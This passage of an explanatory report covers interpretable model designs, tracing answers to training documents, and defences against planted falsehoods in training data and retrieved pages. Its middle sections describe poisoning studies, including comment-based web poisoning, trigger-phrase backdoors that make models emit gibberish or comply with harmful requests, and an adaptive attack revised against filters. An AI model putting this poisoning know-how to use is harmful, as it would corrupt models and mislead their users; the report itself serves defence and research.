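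The team's steering benchmark tested the reverse, strengthening a concept. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept was present and how well the text read.

| Model and method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
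| After pretraining, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training that included steering, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but prompting produced better writing. Madsen and colleagues imagine a user who traces a bad answer to a concept, inspects similar training passages and corrects the answer by steering. Because the ratings of concept strength and writing quality don't measure truth, their benchmark doesn't show how often this would turn a false answer into a true one.

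### Smaller concept lists and sparser networks

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) had already applied concept bottlenecks to text generation, with a design called CB-LLM. Earlier concept bottleneck models for text only classified it, and one was limited to 250 examples because it needed several GPT-4 queries per text. CB-LLM has a side channel for information outside its concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues explain that CB-LLM uses adversarial training to remove concept information from this channel, which makes the concepts harder to bypass.

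CB-LLM's concept lists are short and specific to a task. According to Madsen and colleagues, the list for one set of news articles included world, sports, business and technology news. Such concepts let a person see that a text has drifted into sport, but not whether a match result in it is true. A developer would have to count false claims with and without the layer to show that it reduces errors.

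These designs make the last step of the computation readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the whole network easier to read by removing most of its connections. They trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

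They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it, called a *circuit*. Each circuit still worked when they froze everything else at its average value, and removing only the circuit badly damaged performance. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

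The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records its type. A later component finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The researchers used another circuit to predict an error. This circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another, with two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average. For example, two opening brackets would give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. As they predicted, the model failed on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

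This is good evidence that a readable model can help people find the cause of an error, at least in code. But the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. A false statement about a court case may involve much more of the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues consider sparse models very inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

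*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. The pretrained ordinary model it used for comparison had only 70 million parameters.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

Another way to investigate an answer is to search the training data for its words, which requires no change to the model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is open. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer:

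1. Find the longest word-for-word matches between the answer and the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each match, and keep the matches with the lowest results. These tend to be long and unusual. The tool keeps 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages for each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and passages from the same document.
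5. Rank the documents by how well their words fit the question and answer.

In one example, OLMo linked the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in a training document. A user could then open it, read the context and judge whether the source was reliable.

The tool would highlight a copied myth as readily as a copied fact, so a match does not show that a claim is true. A missing match also proves little, since a model can state a fact in new words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Retraining the model without a document would directly test whether that document caused an error, but developers can rarely afford to do this. They can still use the matches as a list of suspect pages to check and perhaps filter out.

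Rewording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with variables and other names changed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than a rival method, because every new name breaks a match. Steerling's search by meaning might work better on reworded text, but it may return passages on the same subject that never influenced the answer.

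### How explanations affect users

An explanation protects users only if it leads them to reject false answers. A list of sensible-looking concepts or a highlighted match from a real web page might instead make them trust those answers more, just as the models' own causal explanations made medical myths more believable in Nan's review.

A simple accuracy score can hide this harm. Suppose people judge 100 answers, of which 80 are true and 20 are false, with these invented results:

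| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 72 | 76 |
| False answers accepted | 12 | 15 |
| Correct judgements in total | 80 | 81 |

People make slightly more correct judgements with explanations, but they also accept a quarter more false answers.

Guide Labs tested whether people recognized Steerling's concepts and whether the concepts' names fitted. For OLMoTrace, Liu and colleagues had an expert, and later GPT-4o, rate the retrieved documents for relevance from 0 to 3, though even a highly relevant document can be wrong. In the final version, GPT-4o gave the first document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50.

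A direct test of the effect on users could work as follows:

1. Collect true and false answers from the model, including some popular myths, and check them against independent sources.
2. Randomly assign people to see the answer alone, the answer with its explanation, or the answer with an explanation that belongs to a different answer.
3. Give a fourth group the answer and ordinary web search.
4. Record how often each group accepts true answers and false ones, and how long they take.

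If the mismatched explanation increases trust as much as the real one, people are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The group with web search shows whether users would catch more errors by looking up the fact.

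## Keeping planted falsehoods out of the training data

Tools such as OLMoTrace can lead a developer to a suspect training document, but only after the model has learned from it. Removing the document before training is cheaper than retraining, and more urgent if someone planted it. An attacker can poison a corpus without access to the developer's computers, because most pretraining text comes from automated crawls of the public web, where anyone can publish a page, edit an open encyclopedia or comment on another person's site.

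### What survives crawling and filtering

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public discussion pages, where visitors add comments below an article. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates how likely a planted comment is to end up in a finished corpus:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering),

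where each probability applies only to pages that passed the step before. They started with 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, whose archives supply most open corpora, and applied the filters behind a corpus called Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software reduces the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
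| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, though the paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so pages with comments could expose more of the training data to planted falsehoods than Wikipedia does. This comparison assumes that an attacker reaches every page with comments.

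Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. They posted nothing on live websites, so moderators and spam filters had no chance to remove the planted text. They also counted every page with comments, including those that require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, at most 23% allowed commenting without an account. Including only these pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, if they pass the later steps as often as the others.

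Deduplication did not affect how much of the poison survived, probably because it compared whole documents, and two different articles with the same comment are still different documents. Rewriting the corpus with a language model, which at large scale helps models recall true facts, removed some kinds of poison much better than others. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, but fluent claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

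The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, in which GPT-4.1 revised the comments over several rounds using the filters' results. The revised comments did not get through significantly more often. The filters evaluate the whole page, so the wording of one short comment may matter little. For the same reason, an absurd comment can get through on a good page, as did one claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

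### Medical falsehoods in a tiny share of the text

In a 2025 Nature Medicine study, Alber and colleagues tested how false text in training data affects a model's medical answers. They used the Pile, a popular open corpus. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which came up more than 14 million times in the corpus. They had GPT-3.5 write false articles, then trained models on versions of the Pile in which these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics, and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

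The team then tested a smaller share of poisoned data. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation led to 4.8% more harmful content. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. TechSpot adds that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level, but it's hard to tell how much of that the poisoning caused without the rate for an unpoisoned model. An increase of 4.8% matters in medicine, but it doesn't support the claim in Tangermann's headline that the whole model is compromised.

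The poisoned models did as well as the others on five standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, says the false text went into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. TechSpot gives a more plausible account, in which Llama 2 appears only in an estimate that a similar attack on it would need 40,000 articles.

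### Fixed counts and fixed percentages

That estimate assumes an attacker must supply a fixed percentage of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of another kind of attack depended instead on the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt includes the trigger.

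With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. In further experiments, the number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in whether two other attacks worked. One used a trigger to switch the model from English to German, and the other used a trigger to make a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests.

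None of these behaviours was a false statement of fact. Still, the two ways of measuring poison lead to very different estimates of risk. The table uses assumed lengths of 500 tokens per article, as in Alber and colleagues' vaccine experiment, and 1,680 tokens per document, the average in Souly and colleagues' study.

| Size of the corpus | Articles needed to fill 0.001% | Share filled by 250 documents |
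|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 2,000 | 0.00042% |
| 2 trillion tokens | 40,000 | 0.000021% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 300,000 | 0.0000028% |

If an attack's success depends on the percentage of documents poisoned, a larger corpus protects the model, because the attacker must publish 150 times as much to poison the largest corpus as the smallest. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus gives no protection and makes them harder to find. Suppose the average document has 1,000 tokens and a developer inspects a million documents at random. The developer can expect to find two or three of the 250 poisoned documents in the smallest corpus, but has less than a 2% chance of finding any in the largest. If 0.001% of the documents were poisoned, the developer could expect to find about ten in either corpus.

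A false fact probably falls somewhere between the two cases. An invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so clean text never contradicts it. True accounts contradict a false claim about vaccines, and a larger corpus usually contains more such accounts. But even a very large corpus may contain almost nothing that contradicts a false claim about an obscure person or a small town.

Graf and colleagues tested ordinary claims without a trigger by training models on planted opinions, such as that Citroën is better than Renault. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the planted preference than to its opposite. A model with 65 million parameters shifted by 9.5 percentage points when poison made up 0.01% of its training tokens. A model with 709 million parameters shifted by 11.1 points at a tenth of that rate, 0.001%. Because the larger model was trained on more text,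 both models were trained on roughly 260,000 to 280,000 poisoned tokens. This suggests that the number of poisoned tokens matters for opinions too, although other pairs of runs match less closely.

At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need to post about 190,000 comments to get 250 into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible. But 250 comments of 37 words contain only about 3% as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two studies' results can't simply be combined. The number of poisoned examples also isn't decisive for every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted favourable attitudes through fine-tuning data, and their success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned.

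### From a false fact to a wrong decision

Most poisoning studies test a model only on the planted falsehood itself. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined whether the falsehood affected the model's later decisions. They continued training eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same number of statements with the true capitals.

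The models then answered questions in a guessing game, in which a simple program has to pick the capital of a given country from a board of eight cities. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each on whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. It can still pick the right city if one answer is wrong. The program never changes, so any difference in its picks must come from the model's answers. The table shows four of the models after 1,000 statements per country.

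| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital (true training → false training) | Game picks the true capital (true training → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

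When asked directly, every model almost always preferred the falsehood, but only a minority of each model's games ended with the false capital. Many of the extra errors were unrelated cities. If some of the seven answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the city that best fits all of them may be Madrid.

The reverse also happened at a lower dose of 500 statements. Qwen2.5 1.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 accounted for 12 of the 18 boards on which false training changed a correct pick to the planted one. The training had moved the model towards Berlin without changing which capital it preferred.

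A second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked the resulting models for summaries, opinions and briefings. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 after corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while the others gave 133, 18 or 13.

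The researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the words "arrests for arson" led 58.3% of answers to claim arson arrests, while passages with the number 183 and accurate legal wording led to no such claims. A fact-checker who searched for the false number would therefore miss much of the misleading text.

These doses were far higher than an attacker could expect to achieve on the open web. The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, well over a thousand times the 0.001% in Alber and colleagues' vaccine experiment. The results show the effects a learned falsehood can have, but they provide little evidence about how easily someone could plant one.

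### Source records and filters

Defence starts when text enters the corpus. For every passage, a developer can record the web address, the date of the crawl, whether the publisher or a visitor wrote it, and whether a language model later reworded it. Graf and colleagues propose several uses for such records:

- Strip out visitors' comments, or put them through a stricter filter than the article above them.
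- Give less weight to pages that accept comments from anyone.
- Compare copies of a page from successive crawls, and treat newly added comments as riskier.

They tested none of these. Website owners can also help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast visitors can post. About 85% of the pages with comments ran on WordPress, so changing its default settings could affect many sites.

The next stage is filtering by content. Ordinary quality filters look for spam, broken text and poor writing, so a well-written falsehood can pass them. Filters designed to detect poisoned data have also done badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on fine-tuning data that contained planted examples. Most of the configurations caught none. The best had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.378 and still missed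 most of the planted examples. These examples were meant to make a model leak private data, so a filter for false facts might do better or worse. But they were hard to find because they looked like normal text on the subject, as planted falsehoods also do.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences against their own attack. None reliably stopped the attack, even when they gave the filter an exact description of it.

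False alarms are a bigger problem in pretraining, where poison is much rarer. A filter that caught 90% of planted documents and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would be far better than any of these. Yet in a corpus of 15 billion documents, 250 of them planted, it would remove 225 planted documents and about 15 million others. Losing a random 15 million documents might be acceptable, but filters rarely make mistakes at random.

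### Comparison with trusted knowledge

Alber and colleagues' own defence was a screen based on a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". The screen finds medical terms in a passage, works out which relation the passage asserts between them, and flags the passage if the graph doesn't contain that relation. The check follows fixed rules, so a person can see which relation caused the warning.

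The team screened the answers of trained models, not the training data. NYU Langone reports that the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that 81.3% of its warnings were correct and gives an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures don't quite agree, since the catch rate and F1 score imply that about 80.3% of the warnings were correct.

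As with the hallucination probes, most of the screen's warnings could be wrong where harmful passages are rare. If half of the test passages were harmful, the screen must have flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 passages were harmful, it would catch 92 of them and raise more than 2,000 false alarms. The test may have used a different mix, so a hospital would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own model's answers.

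The same screen could filter medical text before training, but a mistake there would delete the passage instead of prompting a second look. New findings would be most at risk, because the screen can only match claims against what someone has already entered in the graph. It could also miss a false dose or an exaggerated risk if the basic relation is correct. An adaptive attacker might plant such claims, and neither NYU Langone nor TechSpot mentions any test of that case. The reference material needs checking too. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the main index of medical research, includes treatments that later evidence has overturned.

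### Coordinated copies

An attacker who needs hundreds of documents leaves a pattern that a single document doesn't show. Deduplication of whole pages often misses it, so a developer has to compare smaller units:

1. Split each page into paragraphs and comments, and record the source of each.
2. Extract the factual claims and group those that mean the same thing.
3. For each group, count the independent sources and note when each first appeared.
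4. Send a group to a human reviewer if it appeared on many unrelated sites within a short time, especially if most copies came from visitors' comments or new websites.
5. If the copies turn out to be coordinated, count them as one source or remove them.

News, press releases and popular jokes also show this pattern, so it is a reason to look closer, not proof of an attack. The studies discussed here don't report what share of planted falsehoods this method catches. It would also be expensive, because it requires running a language model over billions of pages to extract the claims. Restricting it to subjects where a falsehood could do serious harm, such as medicine and elections, would reduce the cost.

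A patient attacker could spread copies of a planted falsehood over several years. The Pravda network published more than 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024. Against a campaign of that scale, filtering out a list of known sites may work better than any analysis of the text.

### Training after the poison

If some poison gets through, later training may weaken its effect. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly reduced the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

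Planted opinions also faded in Graf and colleagues' larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, poisoned data had shifted preferences by 11 to 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2 to 3 points after clean instruction tuning. TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning nor prompt changes repaired Alber and colleagues' medical models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Graf and colleagues measured brand preferences, while Alber and colleagues measured harmful medical answers.

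Tian and Rizoiu found that further training on clean text doesn't remove a planted falsehood if the text doesn't mention its subject. After 2,048 more training updates on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Ordinary web text might have worked better, because some of it would have named the true capitals.

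Training on the true capitals corrected the models' direct answers. When false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but won only 10.8% of their games, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. After the same correction, models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4%, and models that had seen them alongside the true ones won 82.7%. Poisoning therefore doesn't always cause this collapse, and the result comes from one model with three training runs. Still, correct direct answers aren't enough to show that a model has been repaired.

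### Tests of the finished model

General benchmarks are close to useless for finding a specific planted fact. Besides the five medical tests that missed Alber and colleagues' poison, Tian and Rizoiu compared models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Qwen3.5 9B scored only 0.31 points lower after training on false capitals than after training on true ones, a difference well within chance. A more useful test concentrates on the claims at risk:

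1. Collect suspicious claims from the earlier stages, including those in text that the filters removed, since other copies may have got through.
2. Ask about each claim in several wordings, and let the model write its answer instead of choosing between two options. Some of Tian and Rizoiu's models ranked the true capital higher but wrote the false one.
3. Ask for summaries and advice on the subject without mentioning the claim. Score the story and its details separately.
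4. Set tasks that depend on the fact, as in the guessing game.
5. Run everything on a comparison model as well, ideally one trained on the same text without the suspicious documents.

The comparison is needed because models also make mistakes without poisoned data. The neutral bushfire models often reported a count of 133, though they had never seen the Facebook posts. Training a second large model is rarely affordable, so a developer may have to compare against an earlier version or a smaller model. Testers cannot use a list of this kind to find a falsehood that nobody suspects, and they will miss a backdoor unless they happen to use its trigger.

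### What strict filters remove

The simplest protection is to accept text only from a short list of trusted publishers, but this conflicts with the advice to diversify sources. Attackers can easily plant text in forums, small websites and comment sections, which are also where many rare facts appear. Keeping only claims that several independent sources confirm would remove most planted falsehoods, along with every true fact that only one source reports.

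Such rules can have uneven effects, as state-run news shows. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in the FineWeb corpora, two open collections of web text. Their definition of state media ranges from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets under government control. The table shows the share of all pages in four languages that came from state media, and how much of that share came from government-controlled outlets.

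| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |

A ban on all state media would remove more than 6% of the text in Māori and in Scottish Gaelic, none of it from controlled outlets. Banning only controlled outlets would keep that text but remove about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. Keeping those pages could bias a model, however. Li and colleagues cite work by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Controlled outlets also publish plenty of accurate news, so their share of a corpus doesn't measure how much of the corpus is false.

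An outlet's label can also change while its older articles remain in the corpus. In 2025, the database behind the study reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. A filter that applied the new label to old pages would discard articles written when the same database classified the agency as independent.

Independent publishers are choosing to leave the corpus. Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last part of this rise to publishers that opted out of web crawling in 2024. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. State media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the effect on English is probably small, but the change would be less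 diluted in a language with little other text.

Some developers filter by subject as well as by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed some topics from its Russian-language data to keep out state propaganda. They reasoned that unfiltered text would teach the model a one-sided view, including justifications of military aggression. But a filter based on topic alone would also remove the work of exiled journalists and Russian critics of the war, who write about the same topics in the same language.

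Publishing training data involves a similar trade-off. Graf and colleagues warn that when developers publish their corpora and filters, attackers can use them to practise, although the researchers' own adaptive attack gained little from this. Publication also helps defenders. Because FineWeb is open, Li and colleagues could count the state media in it, which no outsider could do for a closed chatbot's training data.

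A developer can reduce the damage by setting a separate filter threshold for each language and subject, and by having people who read the language check a sample of what the filter removed. If half of the rejected Uyghur pages are accurate local reporting, the threshold is too strict for Uyghur, even if the same setting works well for English.

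## Protecting answers against false text in prompts and retrieved pages

A model trained on clean data can still be given false text in a prompt or a retrieved page. The user may misremember a fact, a search may return one wrong page among several good ones, or the web may have only false pages on the subject. These situations need different defences. For example, comparing pages can expose a single false one, but it doesn't help when they all repeat the same false claim.

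### False details in the question

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. They then repeated the test with a warning in the prompt.

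| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best model | 53% | 23% |

The abstract gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", but that range can't include the results with the warning, which lowered GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, since the most probable continuation of a case that mentions a disease may well present the disease as real.

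All 300 cases contained an invented detail, so these rates don't measure how often the warning makes a model doubt something real but rare. As with hallucination probes, false alarms could outnumber the errors prevented if users' questions rarely contain a false detail. A developer should therefore also run each case with a genuine detail in place of the invented one.

The test is also unlike real-world use because it misrepresents facts on purpose, according to *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments. Doctors rarely invent diseases and are more likely to enter a wrong value for a real test, which might be harder for a model to detect.

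Newer models don't necessarily do better. The software vendor Respan describes a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases on the same protocol. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions on orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They argue that a single hallucination rate doesn't reflect differences in risk, because acting on an invented treatment protocol may harm a patient, while an invented citation mostly wastes time.

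Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked chatbots with web search about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. They also gave four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions on US and Canadian news, each with one false detail added, such as a figure credited to the wrong organisation. The four had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions.

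| Model | False details it noticed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Guessing among the six options would score about 17%. Claude noticed the false detail in at least 32 questions that it still got wrong, while Grok got at least 11 right without noticing the false detail. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's correct answers to its search, which often found the correct facts anyway. But in the two examples the paper prints, the right choice appears to be "Insufficient information to answer". Grok may have picked that option when no page matched the question. The user would then avoid a false answer but wouldn't learn what was wrong with their question.

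All four models date from 2025, and Anthropic's false-premise results for the later Claude Mythos Preview aren't comparable because the questions were different.

The researchers think the chatbots accept the user's account and then search for pages that fit it. A developer could counter this by having the system list the claims in a question and search for each in neutral words before it answers. For example, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" would become "Who damaged the monastery?" The original question comes from *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment by the US broadcaster NPR with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. Russia had shelled the monastery, and all six chatbots corrected the question.

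Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better response if the user asks it to look at the evidence again. He based this on his own experience with the tools, not on a controlled test.

### One false page among several

To change an answer through search, an attacker needs a page that states the false answer and ranks highly for the question. One page may be enough, and it can take effect as soon as the search engine lists it. Planting text in training data takes longer and works less predictably.

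The most familiar defence, ranking sources by reliability and ignoring the worst, fails when false text moves to another site. In August 2025 NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting the pro-Kremlin Pravda network directly but was citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Chatbots also confused long-established newspapers with propaganda sites that used similar names.

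A system can only rank pages it can read. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that 28.5% of Grok 4's answers in the news study cited the BBC, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5 and none for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, so companies that respect its rules lose a reliable source.

Another defence is to have the model answer from each page separately and then combine the answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a version called RobustRAG:

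1. Divide the retrieved passages into groups that don't overlap.
2. Have the model answer the question from each group alone, so that a false passage can affect only its own group.
3. Combine the answers, either by keeping keywords that enough of them share or by combining the model's predictions as it writes.

### When a majority rule fails

Suppose a user asks whether a town's tap water is safe to drink after a flood, and the correct answer is to boil it first. The system retrieves five pages and generates a separate answer from each. The table compares three ways to combine these answers, assuming the accurate pages are independent.

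| The five pages | Majority of the pages that give an answer | At least four pages must agree | Majority of independent sources, with at least two in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four accurate, one false | Boil | Boil | Boil |
| Two accurate, three false from unrelated owners | Safe (false) | Abstain | Safe (false) |
| Two accurate, three false copies from one network | Safe (false) | Abstain | Boil |
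| Five false copies from one network | Safe (false) | Safe (false) | Abstain |
| One accurate, four that don't mention the water | Boil | Abstain | Abstain |

One false page doesn't produce a false answer under any of the rules, but three false pages do under a simple majority. Counting independent sources helps if the system can tell that the three pages are copies, but an attacker who knows this will spread them over sites with no visible connection. Requiring four pages to agree prevents the false answer whether or not the system can detect the copies, but the user then gets no answer about the water.

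Separate answers make it possible to calculate how many false pages a system can withstand. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the next has v₂, each false page can at worst remove one vote from the leader and add one to its rival. The leader is therefore certain to survive f false pages if

v₁ − v₂ > 2f.

If all five original pages support the true answer, the lead is 5 and the answer stays correct with two false pages but not with three. If only three address the question, the lead is 3 and the answer stays correct with just one false page. The guarantee holds whatever the false pages contain, so an adaptive attacker cannot defeat it by rewording them. It requires that the original results were good and that the attacker can place only a limited number of pages among them.

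RobustRAG's guarantees follow similar reasoning but apply to its own ways of combining text. Xiang and colleagues certified a minimum response quality for some of the questions in their datasets. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, overstates this result by describing RobustRAG as proving that accurate responses are "always returned".

Readers should also check how many false pages a test contains. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples several groups of three texts from the retrieved results and combines their numerical representations in a way designed to resist false text. Its default test retrieves eight texts and makes 20% of them false, which is 1.6, rounded down to one. About 63% of the possible groups of three would leave out that one false text. With two false texts, only about 36% of the groups would leave out both, so most groups would include false text.

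### Conflicts between pages, and between pages and memory

A system can look for signs that pages are false instead of counting votes. *RAGSentinel* describes TrustRAG, a method by Zhou and colleagues that needs no extra training. TrustRAG first groups pages with similar content and removes groups that look like a coordinated attack. It then checks the remaining pages against one another and against what the model learned in training.

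Both steps have weaknesses. Accurate news reports of one event also resemble each other, and an attacker can vary the wording of false pages. The model's own knowledge is useful for established facts, such as the capital of France, but not for this morning's events. Relying on it more heavily can also make a model reject a correct page. In the news study, 8.2% of all classified errors occurred because a chatbot overrode retrieved information with its own reasoning or beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%.

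Other methods work on the model rather than the pages. InstructRAG makes the model state how it separates useful passages from irrelevant ones. CrAM starts by finding the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers on a small set of examples, which makes it one of the few defences here that use interpretability.

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* tests whether models can resolve a conflict between texts by judging their content and origin. For each of 500 simulated cases, it gives the model an authentic medical guideline and an altered version, and asks which is more trustworthy. A hospital system would face a harder task, because its search might return only the altered guideline, with no authentic one for comparison.

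### What the defences cost

Answering from five pages separately takes five runs of the model, plus a step that combines the answers. If 30% of a product's questions have their answer on only one retrieved page, a rule that requires two sources could lower ordinary accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points. Answering separately also fails when a question needs facts from two pages, such as one that names a film's director and another that gives the director's birthplace.

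The most drastic defence is to retrieve nothing. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy on US and Canadian news fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the chatbot. Few companies could accept that drop in a news product. A company whose users ask mainly about settled facts would lose less accuracy.

More than 70% of the errors in the news study occurred because the chatbot found no useful page or answered from a related page with different details. For example, a Hindi article stated that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found an English page with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. No attacker was involved, and both pages may have been accurate. A defence that discards suspicious pages could make such errors more common, especially in languages for which search returns few local sources. All the chatbots did worst in Hindi,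 with an average accuracy of 79%.

### Subjects that only false pages cover

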